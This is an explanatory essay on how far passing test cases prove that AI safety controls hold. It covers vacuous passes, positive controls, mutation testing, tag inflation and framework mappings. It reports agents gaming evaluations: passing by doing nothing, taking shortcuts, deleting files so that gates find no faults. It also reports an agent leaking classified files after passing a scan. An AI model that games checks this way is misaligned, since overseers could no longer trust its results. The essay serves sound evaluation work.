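# When a passing test case counts as evidence that a safety control holds

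## What does a passing test case record, and what is it asked to prove?

Developers check AI systems by running large sets of test cases against them. Each case has an input and a rule for whether the system's response passes or fails. Many organisations also keep a list of safeguards that a system must have, drawn from laws, standards or their own policies, and label each test case with the safeguards it seems relevant to. A reader can then look up a safeguard, see passes listed beside it and conclude that the safeguard works. That conclusion is sometimes right, depending on facts about the tests that the list of passes does not show. People in software testing, statistics, psychological measurement, auditing and the philosophy of evidence have studied what those facts are.

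A control is a safeguard that a system or its operator must have, such as keeping one customer's data away from another. A test case consists of one set-up, one input and a rule for deciding whether the outcome passes or fails. Testers call whatever applies that rule the oracle, which may be code that searches a reply for a forbidden string, a second AI model that grades the reply, or a person who reads it. A tag is a label on a test case that names a control the test is supposedly relevant to.

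Computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have a method, Assurance 2.0, for building assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a claim as a precise and meaningful statement about a system and its environment. It defines evidence as a coherent collection of tests, reviews and analyses that measures some property of the system, where the measurement supports a useful inference.

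### An invented example

In this invented example, an operator runs an AI service that many customers share. The operator's test suite has 200 cases with 700 tags in total, an average of 3.5 per case. Every case passed on the latest run.

The isolation control reads "no session receives another customer's data", where a session is one customer's conversation with the service. Sixty cases are tagged with this control. The measurement control reads "the operator measures the rate of harmful answers before every release, by a documented method, and acts on the result", and 50 cases are tagged with it. The other 590 tags are for other controls.

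In an isolation case, for example, a tester might plant a made-up invoice number in customer B's records, open a session as customer A and ask for B's latest invoice. The oracle, a short program, searches the reply for the planted number. If the number is absent, the case passes.

The operator's dashboard shows one row per control, such as "isolation 60 of 60" and "measurement 50 of 50". An executive, customer or auditor will probably read the first row as "isolation works".

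### Measured claims and useful claims

The invoice case recorded only that one build of the invented service, given one set-up and one question on one day, produced a reply that did not contain the planted number.

What a pass shows depends on details that the pass mark leaves out. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say a test result should come with its provenance: the oracle, the test suite, the method of generating the tests and measuring their coverage, the platform that ran them, and the versions of the requirements and the software. They suggest binding the provenance to the results, for instance with a cryptographic checksum, to protect the integrity of both. Without provenance, nobody can tell whether a result of "60 of 60 passed" belongs to the build now serving customers or to last month's. Such a result is also what they call aggregated evidence,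 many separate observations collected into one statement, and anyone who reruns a few of the cases has to rebuild that statement.

Good provenance makes a result trustworthy as a record, but it does not yet make it evidence. On Bloomfield and Rushby's account, observations are "merely data" until someone ties them to a claim. A tag does this in a weak sense. But Bloomfield and Rushby also want a process or theory that justifies the tie by explaining why results of this kind bear on a claim of that kind. A tag doesn't include that explanation, whether a person typed it or a script added it.

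They then distinguish measured claims, which state what the evidence is, from useful claims, which state what the evidence means. Getting from a measured claim such as "No failures in *n* tests" to a useful one such as "The system has a reliability of 0.99" takes a theory of testing.

Their recurring example uses a test coverage standard called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Roughly, the tests must show that each condition in each of the program's decisions can change the outcome of that decision on its own. In their example, the measured claim is that tests written purely from the program's requirements achieve MC/DC on the code, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. Someone has to supply the short argument that connects the two, which is that if tests written only from the requirements exercise every part of the program, then no part of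 the program is unused by the requirements.

Separating the claim about what was measured from the useful claim drawn from it can expose a mistake in one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group where to add armour to aircraft. Examiners had counted the bullet holes in damaged planes that returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage, 1.55 on the fuel system and 1.11 on the engines. Because every plane in the sample had returned, the counts showed how much damage each part could take on a plane that still made it home. Someone who first writes down what the examiners measured has a chance to notice this before concluding that the fuselage needs the armour. Planes with badly hit engines had mostly not returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where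 the returning planes had the fewest holes.

In the invented service, the measured claim is that all 60 cases with the isolation tag passed on a certain build. The useful claim is that no session receives another customer's data, which is the control itself. That claim covers every session, including those in which real customers type things no tester thought of, while the test results cover only 60 past conversations that testers arranged. With decent provenance, nobody need dispute the measured claim, and the difficulty is in inferring the useful claim from it.

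Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) focus on the same difficulty in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, their review of 240 documented testing practices. They write that claims without evidence give baseless confidence, and that gathering evidence without a claim to test leads to unfocused testing that fulfils a process but informs nobody's judgement. They worry most about having both claims and evidence with no sound argument connecting them, because this looks like assurance. They identify eight assumptions that established methods make about the system under test, and argue that AI agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that keeps memories between sessions is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change to it. Testers may satisfy every process requirement and still have no warrant for inferring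 how the agent will behave in the field. The point about memory would also apply outside the military, to any service whose AI retains memories between sessions.

### "Verified"

In practice, a single word can turn a claim about what was measured into a claim about what is useful. *DataOps-driven CI/CD for analytics repositories* (Valiaiev, 2025) proposes a way to govern the database queries that a company's analysts write. It isn't about AI safety, but it keeps the same kind of records. Valiaiev derives twelve controls from a literature review, designs automated checks that run when an analyst submits a change, and matches each control to its checks in a matrix. Valiaiev gives ten of the twelve controls the status "Verified", for the stated reason that at least one automated check enforces them.

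The first control, Versioning, requires all queries to go through a shared repository and forbids ad hoc queries in the data warehouse, the company's central store. It is marked "Verified" based on two checks. One rejects changes that come from an out-of-date copy of the repository. The other blocks submissions at set times, such as Fridays and holidays, when too few engineers are around to fix a breakage. Neither check is triggered when an analyst breaks the rule by typing a query directly into the warehouse.

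The Validation control has the same problem on a larger scale. It allows tables in the warehouse only if an automated pipeline produced them. As Valiaiev describes them, its ten checks all inspect code that somebody has already submitted to the pipeline, so none would find a table that somebody made by hand. By contrast, one of the Ownership control's checks tests almost exactly what that control requires. The control requires a designated maintainer for each model (here, a stored query that builds a table), and the check confirms that every model has an owner and holds up changes if the listed owner has left the organisation.

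Valiaiev's design is qualitative, and its matrix is useful for showing which controls have no check. The paper also advises a second look at checks that always pass, in case they are too simple. But the label "verified" is wrong for what the matrix records. "Has at least one check" would have been accurate. "Verified" is a useful claim, but the matrix uses it for any control that has a check, regardless of the check's result.

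### Who relies on such records

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. These records establish the measured claim. Article 11, as amended in July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also requires support for the useful claim, since the documentation must be able to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the Act's requirements. Annex IV also requires a description of why the performance metrics suit the particular system, which is probably the closest it comes to requiring the reasoning that connects the two claims. Smaller firms may supply the Annex IV elements in simplified form.

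These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products.

In the United States the pressure is political. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have made commitments to the White House, according to a Reuters report of 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no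 deadline for finishing. Still, the companies will presumably show their auditors something like the invented service's dashboard, and the auditors will have to decide how much evidence its rows provide.

### The chain from result to conclusion

For the 60 invented passes to support the isolation control, six things have to be true.

1. Each test ran and could have failed. If the invoice session had crashed before the question reached the service, the planted number would have been absent from the empty reply, and the oracle would have reported a pass. Such a pass is vacuous: it would have occurred whether or not the control worked.

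2. The tag names the right control. SC Media describes an AI agent that hands classified files to unauthorised users after passing a vulnerability scan. The scan covered whether hostile instructions could make the model run malicious code or leak credentials. It never covered whether the retrieval system respected each user's permissions, so a tag for access control on that scan would have been wrong. Tags are also cheap to add, which allows tag inflation, a growth in the number of controls that appear tested without any new observations.

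3. A pass is more likely if the control holds than if it does not. A case can be on topic and capable of failing, and still be so easy that a leaky service would nearly always pass it.

4. The score reflects the property that the control names. The invoice oracle looks for one number. A reply that described B's purchases in detail and omitted the number would pass, though customer A would have received B's data.

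5. The cases span the situations that matter. Sixty questions about invoices would leave open what happens with uploaded files or search results.

6. There are enough of them. If one session in a thousand leaked, 60 sound and independent tests would still all pass about 94 per cent of the time.

Meeting one of these conditions well does not make up for failing another. Six hundred more invoice questions would help with the sixth condition but not the fourth, because the oracle would still check for the same number. The conditions also need different kinds of checking. A program can often establish whether a test ran, but deciding what counts as "another customer's data" takes someone who knows why the operator adopted the control. It makes sense to check first whether each test could have failed, because a case that could not have failed provides no evidence, however well its tag fits and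 however many other cases accompany it.

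## Could the test have failed?

In the invented service, 12 of the 60 isolation cases requested data that did not exist. Like the invoice case, each opened a session as customer A and requested something belonging to customer B, but the script that should have filled B's store had crashed and left it empty. These 12 cases would have passed even with the isolation control switched off, and they look the same as the other 48 on the dashboard.

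Vacuous passes like these have a long history in model checking, a technique in which a program checks whether a property holds in every state a design can reach. Many properties have the form "if P happens, Q follows", which is logically true when P never happens. For example, "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" is true of a chip that never receives a request. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a report by Ilan Beer and colleagues on hardware verification at IBM. They found that typically 20 per cent of formulas were trivially true in first verification runs, and that the triviality always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

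Beer and colleagues detect the problem by replacing part of the formula and running the model checker again. If no substitute for "gets an acknowledgement" changes the answer, that part of the property had no effect on the result. For the idle chip, the property would still hold if the phrase were replaced with "catches fire". *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) recounts how Thomas Ball and Orna Kupferman later applied the idea to testing. On their definition, a test suite passes vacuously if it would also pass under some stricter specification. They also give an example of a suite that exercises every transition in a system but leaves part of the specification untested.

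### Positive controls

Many tests of safeguards pass when something is absent, such as a planted number or a leaked password. These tests are prone to vacuous passes because the absence can have many causes. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a benchmark where language models write a harness, the software around an AI agent that runs its tools, applies its permissions and passes results back to the model. The researchers then run each finished harness with a mock model, a script that issues prepared instructions, and monitor the harness's requests to the model, the files on disk, the command output and the exit code.

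One requirement is that the harness's file tools must not read anything outside the workspace, the folder where the agent may work. To test this, Ge and colleagues put a symbolic link in the workspace that points to a file outside it. The mock model then calls the harness's read tool on the link. The test passes if the outside file's contents do not appear in the requests the harness sends to the model.

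A harness that recognises the link as out of bounds and blocks the read will pass. So will a harness whose read tool is broken and cannot open any file. To separate the two, Ge and colleagues use positive controls, companion tests whose known outcome shows that the main test could have detected a failure. They list three causes of a vacuous pass, assuming that the test's own pass rule is correct, and have a class of control for each:

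- Channel. The read tool's output may never reach the place where the test looks. The control reads an ordinary file and confirms that its contents do appear in a request to the model.
- Same form. The read might have failed even without the rule, for instance because the link was broken. The control opens the same link with the harness's bash tool, which runs shell commands and which this requirement does not cover, and confirms that the outside file is readable.
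- Reverse. The harness may refuse all links, wherever they lead. The control swaps in a link to a file inside the workspace, which the read tool should open as normal.

For the link test, the reverse control also serves as the channel control, because the inside file's contents can appear in a request only if the route works. Controls earn no points, but when one fails, every case that depends on it counts as a fail, whatever that case's own result.

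Of the benchmark's 328 cases, 130 have at least one positive control: 114 have one, 15 have two and one has three. The other 198 presumably need them less, because a test that requires something to appear is hard to pass when the tool isn't working. Positive controls are most common for file operations and permissions, where prohibitions are also common.

Two controls would have been enough for the invented invoice case. First, the tester could ask the same question in a session as customer B, where the planted number has to appear. That control fails if the store is empty, so it would have exposed all 12 bad cases. Second, the tester could ask for A's own latest invoice in a session as customer A, which would catch a service that refuses every question about invoices. Adding two controls need not triple the work, because cases that rely on the same store can share a control, as in Doc2Harness,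 where one control serves six cases. But the control has to run against the same store in the same test run, because an earlier success wouldn't reveal that the set-up script has since crashed.

### Checks that never ran

The 12 cases at least ran, even with an empty store. Jeon describes a release gate that passed without running some of its checks. A release gate is an automated step that blocks new software unless its checks pass, and this one was for a system that looks for set conditions in stored sensor readings. In one run, it passed in 48 seconds after running only six of its eight consistency checks and neither of its two false-alarm checks. One database was not ready, so every check that needed it hit an error, and the gate recorded those checks as unavailable.

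The gate worked as written. For false alarms, it collected the checks that had produced a result, counted the failures among them and passed if the count was zero. No check had produced a result, so the count was zero. "No check in this set failed" is true of an empty set, just as "every request is acknowledged" is true of the idle chip. The consistency rule joined the six available results with a logical "and", and passed unless the answer was False. If there had been no results, it would have received a placeholder for "no answer", which isn't equal to False, so it would have passed as well.

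Both rules counted only the checks that remained after the unavailable ones had dropped out, and nothing compared the number that ran with the number that should have. The builds stayed green for about two weeks. The only visible clue was the short running time, which most people would take as a good sign. Jeon also notes that this case falls outside Ball and Kupferman's theory, because they assume that every test that starts will produce a result.

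The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a failure does. The gate now calculates the expected number of checks from their definitions, so adding a check raises that number, and prints it beside the number that ran. The next build failed because only six of the eight checks had run, a result that the gate had been passing for two weeks. Jeon recommends testing any such rule with an input in which no checks run, because an input in which every check succeeds will never expose the fault.

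The third verdict covers only whether the checks ran. Jeon separately found a detector in the same system that triggered by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If the detector had stopped working, the repaired gate would still have passed the build, because the check would have run and the gate did not fail builds for missed detections.

When something is missing, the right result is sometimes "fail" rather than "unable to determine". *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies gates that determine whether an AI agent has finished a job. If a gate cannot read a file, the agent may have written a bad file, or one of the checker's own files may be damaged. To separate these cases, the operator declares before the run which files the agent must not touch. A missing or unreadable file that belongs to the agent counts against the agent's work, and only a fault in the checker's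 own material counts as a broken check. Otherwise an agent could delete the file it was supposed to fix, and a gate that looks for faults in that file would find none. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defective gates in their own catalogue, in code that had passed review and shipped. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of genuine ones, so it never checked invented cases from a series of law reports that did not appear in the list.

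The 12 invented cases are undetermined under the ownership rule. The empty store belonged to the test set-up, so the service neither passed nor failed. The dashboard row for isolation should read "48 passed, 12 undetermined".

### Removing the safeguard on purpose

A positive control covers one test, or a handful that share a set-up. Engineers use mutation testing to find out how much of a whole suite could fail. They put small deliberate faults into a program and check whether any tests fail. Hill applied this to a verifier, a program that inspects bundles of evidence, mostly evaluation results, before they enter a public registry. The verifier contained 112 statements that each record a reason for refusing a bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time and ran all the tests each time. If every test still passed, no test depended on that refusal.

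When the 112 refusals were deleted one at a time, every test still passed for 75 of them. The suite's 114 tests ran much of the verifier's code, but a test can run a line without checking what it does, which also matters when interpreting code coverage. The project also kept 16 corrupted bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse. On their own, these caught 10 of the 112 deletions, and they could not have caught more than 16. Each bundle can expose at most one deletion, because a bundle that triggers two refusals is still refused when one of them is deleted.

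Hill then fixed the four known defects and added a corrupted bundle for each, as most teams do after an audit. The score went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119, because the fixes added seven refusal statements and the tests covered two of them. The score on the original 112 stayed at 37. Next, Hill added 75 tests, one for each refusal that had been unprotected at the start, which raised the score to 112 of 119.

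That comparison is less impressive than it looks. Each new test demanded the exact refusal that the matching deletion removed, so it was bound to fail when the refusal disappeared. Hill acknowledges that the gain mostly measures the completion of a to-do list. Writing 75 tests is also much more work than fixing four defects. Still, there might not have been an input to trigger each refusal, and Hill eventually found one for all but five lines of code. The result for the four fixes is more informative, because nothing in the method forced it. Repairing the faults that an audit found did not help with the refusals that the audit had not reached.

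Bhardwaj and colleagues got a similar result in *Bounded Loops* by damaging the work that the gates inspect instead of the gates themselves. After they had repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. They then froze the gates and damaged the work in new ways, and the gates accepted 23.3 per cent. The earlier zero had mostly shown that the gates could handle the faults that had guided the repairs.

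A perfect score in Hill's kind of test also leaves a gap, because the test can only delete refusals that already exist. A later version of the verifier caught all 143 deletions. But one of Hill's four known defects was a missing refusal, which the deletion test could not have revealed.

The operator of the invented service could do the same by switching off the isolation control in a test copy and rerunning all 60 cases. Any case that still passes does not depend on the control. The 12 cases with the empty store would all still pass.

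### Agents that pass by doing nothing

With AI agents, a test can also be vacuous because the agent is too weak to fail it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returns only empty replies on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It succeeded on 38 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline, but an agent that does nothing also appears to decline.

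Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such problems. It covers task validity, meaning that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that a positive result indicates success. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, they found task-validity problems in seven and outcome-validity problems in seven. On one, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100 per cent without completing any task. Some later benchmarks use the checklist and report a do-nothing baseline. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that gives one fixed reply and stops succeeds on none of 397 tasks. Capable agents can also get undeserved passes by finding shortcuts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports such passes from an audit of 3,810 passing runs.

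Safety scores are more exposed to this than scores for ability, since doing harm usually takes some competence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a payment page that appears when the user has only asked to download a song. They recorded whether an agent's next action was safe (ask the user first), unsafe (tap "subscribe") or no use at all (tap somewhere irrelevant). These are the results for two of their eight agents, on the 684 moments that they could score automatically:

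| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Harmless in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM avoided harm slightly more often, but it made the safe choice less than a third as often. It avoided harm mostly by missing the relevant button. Tang and colleagues also found that agents more often did nothing useful when they could not see the screen, which fits a lack of ability better than caution. This kind of harmlessness may disappear when a developer switches to a better model.

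Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores agents on how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether an agent refused or failed. Of the 18 models in the paper, Llama-3.1-8B has the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, although it is one of the weakest. Its weakness may not explain that score, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on a test of science questions and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

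A program that gives the same answer every time can also score well. In R-Judge, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). In R-Judge p is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score was higher than those of five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe from unsafe.

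Positive controls also work for agents. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) paired each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin that needs the same steps but contains no trap. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin. During development, they also ran each pair with a small model, aiming for a run in which the harm happened, and required a documented reason for keeping any pair that didn't produce one. Such a run is about the most direct proof available that a test can fail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working in the Claude Code harness, completed 92.0 per cent of the twins but caused verified harm on 20.9 per cent of the risky tasks that counted.

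Benchmark designers disagree about how to score agents that stop partway. *OSGuard* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task and passes the safety checks. *SABER* (2026) gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when a clear safe route existed, and classes such runs as "Incapable", a category that makes up 12.5 per cent of all runs. *BARC-Bench* (2026) lets an agent pass by stopping to ask the user, which is reasonable because asking is often the right thing to do. But its main safety measure is the share of tasks with no violation in five attempts, so an agent that never did anything would get full marks. Readers therefore also need the task completion rate, which many benchmarks don't report. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks measure only safety.

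### Limits of positive controls

Positive controls rule out only the other causes of a pass that somebody thought of. Suppose the read tool of a harness in Doc2Harness cannot open files above a certain size, and the forbidden file is large. The bash tool can open that file, and the read tool can open the small file inside the workspace, so every control succeeds. But the harness passes the main test because of the file's size, not the workspace boundary. Using an outside file and an inside file that differ only in location would fix this gap, though others will remain.

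Tools for finding vacuous passes can also produce them. Hill lists seven occasions when a measuring tool or procedure in the study appeared to succeed without doing its job. After the four fixes, the deletion test first gave a score of 119 out of 119. Two tests were already failing before Hill deleted anything, so the suite failed every time, and the tool counted each failure as a deletion caught. The tool now runs only if the unmodified program passes. Another time, a script reported that the verifier had rejected all 16 corrupted bundles, but the verifier had never started. Jeon counts eleven recurrences of the same kind of mistake during the writing of *Silent Success*, several of them in tools built to prevent it, including one that scanned no files and reported no violations.

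These two studies also provide little evidence of how common the problem is. Each has one author, who examined mainly systems of their own, and outsiders can check Jeon's main figures only against a snapshot that Jeon prepared. The IBM figure is about hardware designs, and Bhardwaj and colleagues searched their own catalogue. An operator who wants to know the rate in a particular test suite will have to measure it, which may not take long. Jeon documents nine cases in which people or programs mistook a description of a system for its state, and a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake in seven.

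## What does tagging a test to a control assert?

A test that could have failed may still test the wrong thing. Anyone who tags a test case to the isolation control is claiming that a pass gives some reason to believe the control works and a failure gives a reason to doubt it. The tag itself is no evidence for this claim, and a wrong tag causes no error because the test runs and passes as before.

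### How tags are made

Software engineers use the term "trace link" for a recorded connection between a requirement and a test. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, an open-source tool that keeps requirements as structured data and files test results under them. In the paper's example, a medical-imaging service must decline to give a diagnosis when an image is too blurred. A developer writes a marker with the requirement's identifier, REQ-MOD-003, above the relevant test. The tool confirms that the identifier exists, treats the marker as a "verifies" link and files the test's result as evidence for the requirement.

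The developer never has to explain why the test is relevant to the requirement. To time the tool, Arief and colleagues ran 400 empty tests, each tagged with a different requirement. That is a reasonable way to measure speed, but an empty test always passes, so under the tool's ordinary rules all 400 requirements would have had passing evidence.

VNVSPEC can also create "verifies" links without anyone deciding to, because its scanner searches the project's files for requirement identifiers and creates links from the mentions it finds. A comment such as "REQ-MOD-003 still needs a test" would presumably produce a link too. The link doesn't count as a pass, since the tool computes its verdicts from results, but it makes the requirement look covered.

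Some evidence comes from adapters, which are code that wraps a machine-learning model and reports a result for each requirement. In release 0.3.2, the adapters record a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria, the conditions that define success. Arief and colleagues disclose this and tell projects to supply their own rule. If a project doesn't supply one, the adapters record a pass regardless of what the model does.

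The tool applies a stricter rule to broader requirements. The blur requirement derives from a general requirement that the service must not return a diagnosis when input quality is outside the range it was designed for. A pass on the blur test does not count towards the general requirement, which stays "inconclusive" until it has its own test. That seems right, because an image can be unusable without being blurred.

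### 200 observations, 700 passes

The invented service ran 200 test cases, but its dashboard shows 700 passing control results. The other 500 are tag inflation, which comes from adding tags rather than observations. Suppose the operator adopts a new framework and maps two of its requirements to each existing control. Each existing tag then adds two more, and the dashboard rises to 2,100 passes without a new test run. All the results from one test case also depend on the same oracle. If that oracle were broken, it would invalidate an average of 3.5 results before the new framework and 10.5 after it, and most readers would take those results for separate checks.

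One test can properly have several tags. Promptfoo makes a tool for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its *Cross-Session Leak Plugin* generates pairs of prompts in which one user shares a secret and another tries to extract it. The result bears on both isolation and privacy, so there is no need to run the test separately for each.

Thirteen tags in Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* are harder to defend. The document matches the company's families of tests to a voluntary US guide to managing AI risks. Of the 21 items it lists from the guide's section on measurement, it tags 13 with "excessive-agency", a family that checks that an AI system does not take unauthorised actions. Four of the 13 have no other family listed, and one of those four requires the system to be "valid and reliable". A chatbot that got every answer wrong could pass the tests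 for that item, provided it took no unauthorised action.

Several of the 13 are also controls that testing a model can't verify. Item 4.1, as Promptfoo words it, requires feedback processes through which users can report problems, and a model's behavior in a test can't show whether the company has them. Promptfoo partly concedes this by warning that items 3.3 and 4.3, on feedback and business value, need more than automated testing, but it still counts the excessive-agency family toward both. The 50 tags on the invented measurement control raise the same doubt, because that control is a duty of the operator.

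The user guide *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks* describes a tool that uses such a mapping to mark each control PASS or FAIL from the results of its test families. One family, which tests for leaks between sessions, counts towards 13 controls in five frameworks, including the EU AI Act's ban on live remote biometric identification. All three families mapped to that ban look for exposed personal data, so a camera network that illegally identified passers-by would pass if it kept its records confidential. The guide also maps its excessive-agency family to the same 13 NIST items as Promptfoo does. The two mappings probably share an origin, and if they do, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is correct.

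A tag that was correct when someone added it can also become wrong later. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a numbered list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. According to the AI Red Team Wiki, sensitive information disclosure moved from sixth place to second. Excessive agency is now sixth, so an old leak test still tagged "LLM06" counts towards that risk instead. Current documentation can also be inconsistent. Giskard's *Data Privacy & Exfiltration (OWASP LLM 05)* lists a test for leaks between sessions under risk 5 alone, while its *Data Privacy Exfiltration* links the same category of tests to risks 2 and 5.

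Doorstop, another requirements tool, guards against this by flagging a link as suspect when the requirement it points to changes. VNVSPEC has no such warning, and its evidence never expires. But its published catalogues of requirements never reuse an identifier for something else, and each mapping names the edition of the standard it cites. Either practice would have prevented the confusion over "LLM06".

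### Tags inherited from other frameworks

An operator who has to satisfy several frameworks will usually use a published mapping to copy test results from framework A to framework B, because this is quicker than tagging every test again. Whether this is legitimate depends on how the mapped controls are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which sets out the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticizes many mappings for showing only that two items are related in some way.

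They offer several more informative styles of mapping. One uses five relations from set theory: equal, subset, superset, "intersects with" (the two overlap, but each includes something that the other lacks) and no relationship. The mapper also has to choose a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing wording), semantic (comparing meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out the two items). This choice can change which relation applies. For example, two NIST frameworks each have an item on managing credentials, one for "authorized devices, users and processes" and the other for "authorized individuals, processes, and devices". The two items intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" mean the same in both.

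An operator who has tested control A may want to conclude that B holds because A does, or may only want to count a test of A as a test of B. These call for different relations:

| Relation of A to B | If A holds, does B hold? | Is a test of A a test of B? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Yes | Yes |
| A is a superset of B | Yes | Only if it tests the part that B covers |
| A is a subset of B | Not necessarily | Yes, of part of B |
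| A intersects with B | Not necessarily | Only if it tests the overlap |
| No relationship | Not necessarily | No |

For example, the isolation control includes a narrower control, "no session receives another customer's uploaded files", so if isolation holds, uploaded files are safe. But the invoice case tests isolation and involves no uploaded files, so its pass should not appear under the narrower control. Any test of the narrower control also tests part of isolation, although invoices could still be exposed even if uploaded files were safe.

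When the relation is "intersects with", neither inference works without a closer look at the particular test. Scarfone and colleagues likewise say an expert has to re-examine each "intersects with" pair before converting it into a second style of mapping, which records how one item supports another. The other set relations convert automatically, but "intersects with" shows only that two items overlap, not how.

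Most published relations may be of this kind. The Secure Controls Framework is a general catalogue of security and compliance controls. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) relates the catalogue to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and gives every entry a relation and a strength score. Of the 76 entries for GOVERN 1.0 to GOVERN 3.2, 64 are "intersects with", 11 are "subset of" and one is "equal". Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style mainly for pairs of documents with few intersections.

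GOVERN 1.7, for instance, requires processes for phasing out AI systems safely. It intersects with a control that requires organisations to dispose of or reuse equipment in a way that stops anyone recovering information from it. The two overlap because retired AI servers hold data, but a check that somebody wiped the disks doesn't show whether another system still relied on the retired model. Copying results can also count the same check several times. One control in the catalogue, on publishing policies and standards, intersects with five of the NIST items in these rows, so a single check that the documents exist could become five passes for AI governance.

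The Secure Controls Framework publishes the relations, so a reader can see how many are weak, but a plain tag omits them. Scarfone and colleagues call a mapping without relations a concept crosswalk and suggest using it to point readers to further information, which is about all a plain tag can do.

Chains of mappings are even weaker. For example, isolation overlaps with a requirement to protect personal data, which overlaps with a requirement to delete personal data on request, but a test of isolation does not show whether deletion works. In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) found that a language model's direct mappings agreed with those inherited through an intermediate framework for 7 of 11 controls. Voicu attributes the four disagreements to ambiguity in how the same control is interpreted across mappings, so it is unclear whether the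 direct or the inherited mappings were wrong.

### How well people and models assign tags

Having somebody check the tags may still leave errors in them. In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues asked 84 software engineering students to correct a list of candidate links between 32 requirements and 17 tests of a small program. The researchers had agreed on 23 true links. No student submitted exactly those 23, although every true link appeared in at least one submission. In most submissions, precision (the share of submitted links that were right) and recall (the share of true links that the student found) were both between 50 and 70 per cent.

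Students who started with poor lists improved them greatly, while those who started with good lists tended to make them slightly worse, losing about seven percentage points of recall on average. The students mostly replaced the lists they were given with their own judgement, which was of middling quality. Experience made no significant difference. The 14 students who reported the most effort on checking the candidate links threw out many true ones, so their final recall averaged 45 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who reported less effort.

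These were students who had about an hour and one small program, and professionals who know their own system may do better. Still, an operator should not assume that suggested tags are sound just because an engineer has approved them.

Simple accuracy would have hidden all of this. There are 32 × 17 = 544 possible pairs of a requirement and a test, and only 23 are true links. A fairly typical student might submit 23 links, of which 14 are right. That student would be wrong about 18 pairs, nine false links and nine missed ones, and right about the other 526, for an accuracy of 96.7 per cent. A student who submitted no links would have scored 95.8 per cent.

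Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both parties assigned labels at random at their actual rates. The student and the researchers each label 23 of the 544 pairs "link", so p_e = (23/544)² + (521/544)² = 0.919. That gives κ = (0.967 − 0.919) / (1 − 0.919) = 0.59. For the blank sheet, p_o and p_e are both 0.958, so κ is zero.

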